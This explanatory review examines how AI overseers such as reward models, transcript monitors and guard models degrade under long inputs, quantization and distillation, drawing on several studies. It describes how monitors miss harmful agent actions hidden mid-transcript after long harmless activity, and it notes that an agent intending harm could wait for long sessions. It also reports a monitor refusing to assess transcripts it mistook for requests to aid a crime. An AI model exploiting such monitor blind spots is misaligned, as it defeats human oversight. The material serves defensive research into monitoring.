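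Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench to measure the results on long inputs. It has 1,900 cases of up to 128,000 tokens and covers seven kinds of task, including summaries, code and safety. In some cases the model picks the better of two answers, and in others it ranks the answers. The correct verdicts come from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, not from human judges. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench and on the two-answer cases at 128,000 tokens.

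| Model | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after | 128,000 tokens, before | 128,000 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 84.4% | 84.3% | 0.8% | 73.9% |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1% | 82.4% | 57.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.6% | 73.1% | 49.6% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 78.1% | 25.2% | 87.0% |

Con-J kept almost all its accuracy on short inputs, but this required both stages. The first stage lowered its RewardBench average by only 0.8 points, but its accuracy on the benchmark's difficult chat questions fell from 69.3% to 64.7%. The second stage raised accuracy on those questions to 68.4%.

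Among the models that already produced usable scores at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gained the most at that length, but it lost 3.4 points on RewardBench, with drops of 5.9 on difficult chat questions and 5.2 on reasoning. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model is sensitive to the change in subject matter, but they do not explain the loss. A method that preserves one overseer's judgment on short inputs can therefore damage another's.

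Comparing scores across lengths is less informative, because the mix of tasks changes with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers did not modify, scored 57.9% at 4,000 tokens and 80.9% at 128,000, probably not because it judges better when it has more to read. The mix also matters when choosing a safety overseer. A high score at 128,000 tokens is no evidence about safety judgments at that length, because 107 of the benchmark's 140 safety cases are in the 4,000-token group and none is in a group above 16,000.

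The repaired Con-J was useful in training. Tang and colleagues had it choose the better of two outputs for each of 4,000 long prompts, then trained a model on its choices. That model improved on a separate benchmark of long documents. Reward models limited to short contexts did not guide training effectively when they made the choices.

### What a score below chance means

Con-J's original score of 0.8% at 128,000 tokens is far below the roughly 50% that a judge would get by picking between two answers at random, probably because most of its outputs contained no usable verdict and the benchmark counted them as wrong. Tang and colleagues found that reward models often ignored the required output format on long inputs, and they attribute the scores below chance to this. It is less likely that Con-J understood the answers but consistently chose the worse one, because it would then have to tell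 better answers from worse ones almost perfectly.

If v is the share of outputs with a usable verdict and a is the accuracy of those verdicts, then:

reported accuracy = v × a

At 32,000 tokens, the original Con-J scored 16.8%. It would get about this score if a third of its outputs were usable and it was guessing on those, or if a fifth were usable and 84% of those were right. In the first case, the judge has no useful judgment at that length. In the second, a developer could recover a good deal of useful judgment by enforcing the output format. Con-J's rise to 73.9% at 128,000 tokens may also reflect both better formatting and better judgment. Reporting v and a separately would show how much each contributed.

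Some zeros have a simpler cause, which is that the input was longer than the model's context window. Gemma-2-27B-IT and Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, which have windows of about 8,000 tokens, scored exactly 0 at every length from 16,000 tokens up.

Missing verdicts also matter in deployment. When a formatting failure leaves the monitor's verdict unreadable, surrounding software that lets the action through by default will miss dangerous actions, while software that blocks it will raise false alarms on harmless ones.

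### Long inputs that fit but get poor judgment

The judgment may be poor even when the input fits in the window and the output is well formed. General-purpose models often get worse as inputs grow. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found this in 18 models on deliberately simple tasks.

Longer inputs can hurt a model's performance even when it can find the relevant passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models that could retrieve everything they needed. A common way to test a long window is to hide one fact in a long text and ask for it. Passing that test does not establish that a model can judge the text.

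Results are mixed for code auditing, which is closer to an overseer's work. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini that was given a set of auditing instructions passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with about 299,000. With a more detailed checklist, it passed all 10. On a second task, performance did not fall as the context grew. Ten runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the results suggest that agents can follow instructions less reliably in a long context and that clearer instructions can help.

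### More misses after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity

In May 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a direct test of monitors. They pointed out that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000.

The researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. They adjusted the instructions for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They then built some long tests by inserting a single, obviously harmful action into a real coding session, and others by surrounding a shorter transcript that contained subtler misbehavior with harmless coding activity.

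The monitors missed the subtler misbehavior 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before it as they did in the original transcripts. Even the obvious actions became much harder to detect, and no monitor caught all of them at the longer length.

Monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a monitor running without extended reasoning detected only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less. A test that always puts the harmful action at the end would therefore overestimate recall.

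The researchers recorded only yes-or-no verdicts and did not measure false positive rates precisely, so the results don't clearly show why a monitor misses more. It may have become more reluctant to flag anything, or it may no longer be able to tell harmful activity from harmless activity. Lowering the threshold for flagging could help in the first case but not the second. The researchers consider comparisons of one model across lengths more reliable than comparisons between models, because differences in calibration matter more between models. Newer versions of all three models may degrade less.

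This finding matters in practice because an agent that intends harm, but is not skilled enough to evade the monitor in a short session, could wait until the session is long. The tests may understate the problem because each harmful episode occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and misbehavior spread across a whole session might be even harder to detect.

### Reminders, repeated checks and fine-tuning

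The Fellows researchers tried several remedies, including giving the monitor more room to reason, which usually raised recall. But Opus 4.6 did not use the extra room, and GPT-5.4 did no better with it on the subtler cases that were preceded by activity.

They also inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped with obvious ones, but not with subtler misbehavior that had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side.

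Checking the transcript repeatedly worked better. The monitor reads everything up to a certain action and gives a verdict, then does the same again later in the session. This gives it a chance to catch a harmful action while that action is still near the end of the text. More frequent checks caught more harmful actions.

However, the amount of text to process rises quickly with the number of checks, because each check rereads the session so far. In a session of 800 actions of 1,000 tokens each, a single check at the end reads 800,000 tokens. Checking after every action reads about 320 million, and checking after every twentieth action reads about 16 million. Storing intermediate results can reduce the computation, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of 40 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of harmless sessions would trigger at least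 one. The real share would probably be lower, because the checks read overlapping text and their errors tend to coincide.

The fine-tuning trials were less successful. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of data:

| Training data | Effect on obvious inserted actions | Effect on subtler misbehavior after harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| Real transcripts with short, artificial attacks | Large improvement | No statistically significant improvement |
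| Artificial business logs with rules to check | Small improvement | Worse |

Making the logs more varied did not help either. The first dataset probably taught the model to notice commands that look out of place, which is most of what it needs to catch the obvious cases. A developer who tested only on those cases would have concluded that the training worked. The researchers judged neither dataset good enough to train a monitor that people would rely on.

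### When harmless sessions look suspicious

Length can also cause false alarms. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5, score an agent's handling of bank transfers from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. The researchers made matched pairs of transcripts, one with a violation and one without, at lengths from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens. They measured the difference in average score:

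suspicion gap = average score with a violation − average score without

With a standard monitoring prompt, the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts shrank as transcripts got longer. For Sonnet 4.5, some harmless transcripts scored higher than harmful ones past 30,000 tokens, and the gap was close to zero beyond 50,000. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because it would let violations through along with harmless sessions.

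To fix this, the researchers split the work between two models. The first reads the full transcript and extracts a neutral list of relevant facts, which they call a ledger. The second sees only the list and scores it against the rules. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most types of violation.

The method might miss a violation that nobody anticipated, because the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four types of violation, and each prompt specified what kind of fact to look for. The neutral wording also sometimes removed cues that the second model needed, which lowered its scores for real violations. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex cases.

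Neutral wording did solve a different problem, which was that the overseer refused to give a verdict. Under the standard prompt, Haiku 4.5 refused to assess one type of violation in 80% to 100% of transcripts, apparently because it thought it was being asked to help with the crime. Length did not cause these refusals, since they were, if anything, more common in short transcripts.

The Fellows researchers mainly found extra misses, while Yang and colleagues found inflated suspicion. The two studies used different prompts, lengths and types of verdict, and the Fellows researchers had tuned their monitors to raise few false alarms. A developer therefore cannot assume which kind of error a longer input will increase, and has to measure both misses and false alarms at each length.

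### Good short-session results gave no warning

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found that monitors can respond very differently to length. The monitors had to detect when an assistant gave one customer a value from another customer's record. A single transcript cannot reveal this if the leaked value looks plausible, so Xu gave each monitor two runs of the same session, with the other customer's data changed, and an explicit rule to block the response if the stated value differed between the runs.

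The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved, so guessing gives 50%. The seven monitors averaged 90.0% on single-exchange sessions and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions, which looks like a mild decline.

The monitors differed too much for the average to describe any of them well. When Xu increased session length from 2 turns to 64, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. The other five monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The short-session results did not predict which monitors would fail, since the two that did were nearly perfect on short sessions.

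These sessions were artificial, and the rule reduced the task to comparing two values. Length may affect monitors differently when they have no such rule and must judge what counts as misbehavior. But if length can make a monitor fail at such a simple comparison, good results on short sessions are weak evidence about long ones. Before release, a developer would need to test each overseer on inputs as long as those it will have to read.

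### Why accuracy can rise with length

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in *ObjexMT*. They gave six models 2,817 conversations in which a user tries, over several turns, to get a chatbot to do something harmful. The models had to state the user's underlying goal in one sentence. A judge model compared each answer with the known goal, using a threshold the researchers had set with human labels.

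Average accuracy rose from 33% in the shortest group of conversations to 81% in the longest, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 22% to 81%. A very short conversation may contain too few clues to the user's goal.

Length may not be the cause of this trend, because the conversations came from three datasets of very different difficulty. Average accuracy was 24% on automatically generated attacks and 81% on attacks written by people. If the human-written conversations were also longer, length would appear to help even if it had no effect. Across individual conversations, the correlation between length and accuracy was slightly negative (−0.15).

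The length groups are also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues describe four equal groups, with conversations under 1,500 characters in the shortest, but they report a median length of 688 characters across all conversations. More than half the conversations would then belong in the shortest group.

Even if the trend is real, it does not conflict with the failures in long transcripts. The longest group begins at 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, far less than the 800,000 tokens in the Fellows experiment. The added text also differed, since later turns in a conversation often restate what the user wants, whereas the Fellows researchers added harmless activity unrelated to the misbehavior. An overseer's accuracy at a given length therefore depends partly on how much of the input is evidence, and a test built from short, dense transcripts will tend to overstate the accuracy of an overseer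 that has to read long, mostly uneventful ones.

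## Quantization: storing the overseer's weights in fewer bits

Developers quantize an overseer to make it cheaper to run. They usually store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and 4-bit weights take about a quarter of the memory. Nearly every weight changes slightly, so quantization can affect verdicts on any input. Few researchers have tested quantized overseers directly, and most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models answering test questions.

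### Rounding weights to a grid

The simplest method replaces each weight w with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

The step s is the distance between neighboring grid points. No weight moves by more than s/2, because the nearest point is never farther away than that. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave each group of 64 weights its own step:

s = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1)

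Here b is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.10 at 4 bits and about 0.0055 at 8 bits. One unusually large weight therefore makes the grid coarser for the other 63. In the two small models that Khan and colleagues quantized, the typical rounding error was about 0.6% of the typical weight at 8 bits, 2.5% at 6 bits, 11% at 4 bits and 26% at 3 bits.

To see how such errors can change a verdict, suppose an overseer multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds up the results. A positive total means "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). On one prompt, all four inputs equal 1:

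| Version | Weights | Total | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.14, −0.46, −0.36 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 8 bits | 0.7000, 0.1378, −0.4575, −0.3583 | 0.022 | 50.6% |
| 4 bits | 0.70, 0.10, −0.50, −0.40 | −0.10 | 47.5% |

Rounding to 4 bits moves no weight by more than 0.04, but three errors all lower the total, and the verdict becomes "safe". On a clearer prompt, with a first input of 5, the total would be 2.82 before rounding and 2.70 after, and the probability of "unsafe" would be about 94% both times.

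Real models add up thousands of such products in each of many layers, and the errors partly cancel. With 64 weights, a step of 0.10 and inputs of 1, the errors could total 3.2 at worst. If they are independent and evenly spread, their typical total is about 0.23.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, state the condition for a changed verdict in terms of the options' scores. Let γ be the gap between the top two scores, and Δ the change that quantization makes to each score. The runner-up overtakes the top option if:

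Δ(runner-up) − Δ(top) > γ

The top option is certain to stay on top if every score changes by less than γ/2. Felicio's half-margin rule is the equivalent for probabilities.

Common methods such as GPTQ and AWQ usually do less damage than plain rounding. They run sample texts through the model to find which errors would most affect its outputs, so the choice of texts influences which of the model's decisions stay the same after quantization. When Yang and colleagues used GPTQ on eight models, a sample in which 75% of the texts were questions the original model was unsure about best preserved its decisions about whether a question was answerable. Samples with fewer such questions better preserved its choices on ordinary multiple-choice tests. A developer quantizing an overseer might therefore benefit from including borderline cases in the sample, although the study did not test overseers.

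### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Quantization can change an overseer's confidence in a verdict without changing the verdict. Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model's probabilities for two options go from 51% and 49% to 95% and 5%. If a developer sends uncertain cases to a person, the original overseer's case would have been sent for review, but the quantized overseer would decide it alone.

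Khan and colleagues measured how the confidence of two models changed: Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion. They gave each model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with its four options in eight different orders. The last column below gives the expected calibration error (ECE) after they averaged each option's probability over four orders.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE, one order | ECE, four orders |
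|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.032 |
| 0.6B | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.087 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| 1.7B | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.097 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.086 |

At 6 bits, little changed. At 4 bits, the smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy but stayed as confident as before, so its calibration error rose from 0.182 to 0.332. Its confidence also became a poor guide to which answers were right. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.69 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

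Much of the damage was position bias. The original 0.6B model put 40% of its answers in slot D, while the 4-bit copy put 78% in slot A, regardless of which option was there. On a question about what would be most useful at home during a power failure, the original model chose flashlights and batteries in all four answer orders that Khan and colleagues examined. The 4-bit copy chose slot A every time, so it was right once.

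The four orders place every option in every slot once, so averaging over them largely cancels out a preference for one slot. In the power-failure question, flashlights and batteries then had the highest average probability, 0.38, and the runner-up had 0.24. Across all questions, averaging raised the 4-bit 0.6B model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%. For a judge that compares two answers, the corresponding remedy is to show it the answers in both orders and average the probabilities.

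Each extra order requires another run of the model, which offsets the savings from quantization. Four runs at 4 bits read slightly more weight data than one run at 16 bits. Two runs at 6 bits read about a quarter less data than the four 4-bit runs and were more accurate, scoring 53.6% with the smaller model. In this experiment, a developer who could run the model more than once and average the results had no reason to go down to 4 bits.

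Developers can also rely only so far on the original model's margins to choose which verdicts to recheck. If quantization does serious damage, even verdicts with wide margins need checking. Reordering the options never changed the original 0.6B model's answers to the questions where its margins were widest, but the 4-bit copy gave different answers to those questions in 51% of the pairs of orders. The figure was 17% for the 4-bit copy of the 1.7B model, which quantization had damaged less.

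Khan and colleagues also added random noise, of the same average size as the 4-bit rounding errors, to the 0.6B model's weights. One noisy copy had about as much position bias as the original, and another had more than twice as much. Two copies of a model with the same amount of noise can behave quite differently, so a developer needs to test the exact copy that will run. The rounding method was the simplest available and the models were very small, so the effects may differ in size for a typical overseer.

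Studies of somewhat larger models found milder and less consistent effects. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested five models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters on five datasets, at 8 and 4 bits. Calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others, and they judged the changes generally minor. Yang and colleagues compared several 4-bit methods on 72 combinations of model and test. Depending on the method, expected calibration error rose in 58% to 67% of the combinations, counting small increases. Accuracy fell more often, in 76% to 85%. Calibration is therefore somewhat more likely to worsen than improve, but a developer cannot assume it will worsen.

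### Confidence in different subjects

An overseer's confidence may be a better guide to whether it is right in some subjects than in others, and a developer might send people more cases from the subjects where confidence is a poor guide. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether quantization changes which subjects those are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 5 and 16 bits, and Cacioli compared two measures of how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

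The M-ratio adjusts for how well the model performs in each subject:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Here d′ measures performance on the questions, and meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as performance predicts. The other measure, AUROC, gives the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and it doesn't adjust for performance.

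| Subject | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts had the worst M-ratio of any subject at 5 bits and the best at 16, and the M-ratio rankings at the two precisions were uncorrelated. The AUROC ranking was identical at both. Cacioli concludes that quantization did not change how subjects ranked on the model's underlying ability to separate right from wrong answers, and that the M-ratio ranking changed because quantization shifted d′ by different amounts in different subjects.

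Some of the change in the M-ratio probably has nothing to do with precision. At 5 bits, science had the lowest ratio of the four subjects on an earlier set of questions (0.788) and the highest on this one (1.352). The ratio is unstable when d′ is small, and science had a d′ of only 0.365 at 5 bits. Cacioli relied on the earlier 5-bit result when training the model to improve its confidence in science, but tests at 16 bits then found no improvement.

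### Guessing when the evidence is missing

An overseer that lacks the evidence for a verdict should say so or pass the case to a person. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested a similar ability with 12,148 ambiguous questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. The right answer to every question is "unknown". For example, a question might mention an old and a young person and ask which of them is forgetful, without giving any clue.

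Three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters answered every question five times at each of five precisions. On average, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits, while the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

Rath and Maliakkal then took the questions on which the 16-bit model had never given a stereotyped answer and counted how many drew at least one such answer after quantization. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text and is a standard way to check quantized models.

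| Model | New stereotyping, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Perplexity was a poor warning of stereotyping, since Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits but the most new stereotyping. The models chose their answers partly at random, so some questions would have drawn a stereotyped answer on a rerun even without quantization. The low figures for new stereotyping at 8 bits suggest that randomness explains little of the increase at 4 and 3 bits.

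Monitors face similar uncertainty when deciding whether a user consented to a command. Quantization could make a monitor guess in such cases instead of withholding judgment, but this is an inference from results on multiple-choice questions about social groups.

Results on other measures of bias are less uniform. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested seven quantization settings on 13 benchmarks. Stereotyping and unfairness in generated answers tended to rise slightly, mainly under aggressive compression, while toxicity fell. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the bias score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.8 to 7.0 at 4 bits and 13.0 at 3 bits with AWQ, on a scale that ends at 100. Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.2 both before quantization and at 3 bits. The same 3-bit Llama, however, scored as less biased than the original on a benchmark that compares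 the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

### Little change above four bits in larger models

Moderate quantization seems to do little harm to larger models. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked copies of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%. In copies quantized to 4.0 or more bits per weight, these shares changed by between −1.1 and +4.4 percentage points, and the share of answers endorsing the stereotype changed by less than 3 points.

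Every copy at 2.8 bits or below lost many of its rebuttals. The table gives changes in percentage points and includes Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that another developer trained from Qwen3.6-27B.

| Model | Bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Answers that only repeat the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | 53% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | 6% or less |
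| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | 6% or less |

The two Qwen copies did not endorse stereotypes more often overall, mainly because many of their answers only repeated the prompt. Among the answers that continued the article, their endorsement rates rose by 3.5 and 10.7 points. The increase for Gemma is uncertain, since it was 16.9 points with the first judge and 5.0 with a second.

These results are compatible with the damage that Rath and Maliakkal found at 3 bits. Quantizers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision, and the copies of Qwen and Gemma labeled "3-bit" stored 4.3 and 4.0 bits per weight. Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit copies probably stored between 2.8 and 4.0 bits per weight, a range Ferrara didn't test. Rath and Maliakkal also used much smaller models. Because the labels can be inaccurate, a developer comparing quantized overseers should measure the bits per weight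 from the model files.

Short tests missed some of the damage. The 2.79-bit Qwen passed checks on refusing harmful requests, accepting harmless ones and avoiding bias in multiple-choice questions, even though a quarter of its article continuations only repeated the prompt. An overseer that writes out its reasoning could likewise pass a test that requires only a label, even if quantization had damaged its longer outputs.

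One of Ferrara's judges also made errors, although neither judge was quantized. Claude Sonnet 5 initially labeled 134 answers that repeated the prompt as endorsements, as if the model had written the stereotype itself, while Gemini labeled none that way. Ferrara then added a rule for such answers. Without it, these errors would have looked like an effect of quantization.

### Quality is a poor guide to safety

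Some developers check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if the quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It measured quality by coherence and similarity to reference texts, and safety by refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

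Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways. In every pairing, the two rose and fell together in some of the six models and moved in opposite directions in the others. This does not prove that the models differ, because if quality and safety were unrelated, chance would produce such a split about 97% of the time in any one pairing. The probability of all six models showing the same direction would be only 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. Either way, a developer could not use quality to predict safety.

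Individual cases are stronger evidence against the shortcut. In nine combinations, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose similarity to reference texts improved by 8.5 points. All nine cases remained after Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 of the safety results, agreeing with the original judge on 89.9% of them.

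Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points by the judge's count, compared with up to 56.8 points for AWQ. The number of bits therefore does not determine the damage, and a good result for one 4-bit copy of an overseer does not show that a 4-bit copy made by a different method will also do well.

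However, a guard model only has to recognize harmful requests, not refuse them, and a quantized model might still recognize harm after it has stopped refusing. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) studied recognition by translating models' internal activations into words just before the models began to answer. The study counted words related to risk, illegality and refusal, and measured how often a dangerous prompt produced more of them than a harmless prompt with alarming wording.

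At 8 bits, this measure changed by no more than 0.011 in any of six models. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 10.5% to 14.6%. The measure barely changed in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so larger models may keep most of their ability to recognize danger at 4 bits.

Internal measurements cannot replace tests of an overseer's verdicts, though. Qwen3-1.7B gave slightly fewer harmful replies after quantization to 4 bits (18.8%, down from 20.4%), even though its internal recognition had weakened. Conversely, Kadadekar found that the internal direction associated with refusal stayed nearly the same in every quantized copy examined, including those that had stopped refusing many harmful requests.

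### Few direct tests of quantized overseers

The direct evidence is mixed and comes mainly from the small decision models Clef and Laya. Clef's accuracy barely changed at 4 bits, while Laya became unstable on unfamiliar questions. Singh and Sajjad also ran a toxicity test that is close to a guard model's work, but on general-purpose models. Quantizing Llama-2-7B to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on that test by 14%, compared with a typical drop of 1% to 4% across their experiments.

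In 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a 4-bit guard model for phones, and reported that its safety scores were about as good as the uncompressed version's. Meta had also removed parts of the network and trained the small model to imitate a larger guard model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding. None of these tests covers a quantized reward model, transcript monitor or LLM judge that writes out its reasoning.

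Researchers still use quantized judges. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely. Nadaf judged the model's answers with a copy of Qwen2.5-72B quantized with AWQ, using the same instructions and thresholds as an earlier study that had used GPT-4o. An answer counts as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

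This measure is sensitive to small changes in the judge. The judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, and Nadaf notes that the misalignment rate mostly depends on how often it gave one particular score. If quantization moved that score across the threshold of 30, the reported rate could change sharply. Nadaf reduces this risk by comparing each result only with a control from the same experiment, since a shift in the judge would tend to affect both. Comparing Nadaf's rates with those from GPT-4o would still be unsafe.

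### Refitting thresholds after quantization

When quantization shifts an overseer's scores, a developer can choose a new threshold using labeled cases that the quantized version has scored. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this approach on models that answer science questions only when they are confident enough. The aim was an error rate of at most 10% among the answered questions, with 95% confidence. The basic procedure has four steps:

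1. Run the quantized model on questions with known answers and record its uncertainty about each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the answers n that the model would give and the errors k among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, which is the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.
4. Choose the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this limit at or below 10%.

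Salem and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times at each precision, each time setting the threshold on a random half of the questions and testing it on the other half.

| Model | Answered, 16 bits | Answered, 4 bits | Mean error, 16 bits | Mean error, 4 bits | Trials over 10% error, 16 bits | Trials over 10% error, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 75.6% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 11% | 9% |
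| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 61.8% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9% | 15% |

The average error rate stayed below 10% at every precision, but more than the intended 5% of trials exceeded that limit. This happened even at 16 bits, so quantization was not the main reason. Some of the excess may come from chance variation in the test halves, which can push the measured error rate above 10% when the true rate is lower.

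To stay under the error limit, the quantized models had to answer fewer questions, and Gemma had the largest drop. At 4 bits, its accuracy on all questions fell by less than 4 points, but the share it could answer under the limit fell from 29.4% to 5.8%. For an overseer that sends unanswered cases to people, a drop of that size would raise human reviews from 706 to 942 per 1,000 cases and cancel much of the saving from cheaper hardware.

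Refitting also cannot repair every kind of damage. Yang and colleagues point out that rescaling an overseer's confidence with a single constant does not reverse verdicts that quantization flipped. If confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, as in the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, no threshold will work well.

Salem and colleagues recommend refitting thresholds whenever the precision changes, but they did not measure the effect of keeping the old ones after such a change. They did measure it after a different change, a new prompt that asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, and the results give some idea of the danger. With the old threshold, the error rate reached 20.3%, twice the limit. Refitting brought it down to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

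## Distillation: copying a large overseer into a small one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the judgments of a large one, the teacher. Unlike a quantized copy, the student is a separate network that may have a different design and far fewer parameters. It can copy the teacher's mistakes and make new ones.

The developer collects a large set of cases, such as prompts or agent transcripts, runs the teacher on them and trains the student on the results. The student may learn from the teacher's verdicts, the probabilities behind them, or written explanations, which it learns to produce along with its verdicts. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts, which took about eight hours. They then trained small guard models,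 with 4 million to 500 million parameters, on its verdicts. One with 66 million parameters classifies a prompt in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while guard models with billions of parameters take seconds.

### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard loss. A classifier gives each option i a raw score z(i) and converts the scores into probabilities:

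p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ over j of exp(z(j)/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a teacher scores a prompt 6 for self-harm, 3 for harmful advice and 0 for safe. At T = 1 the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and at T = 3 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 3 the student can more easily learn that this prompt is closer to harmful advice than to a safe request.

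The loss combines the correct labels with these softened probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) × H(y, q) + α × T² × H(p′, q′)

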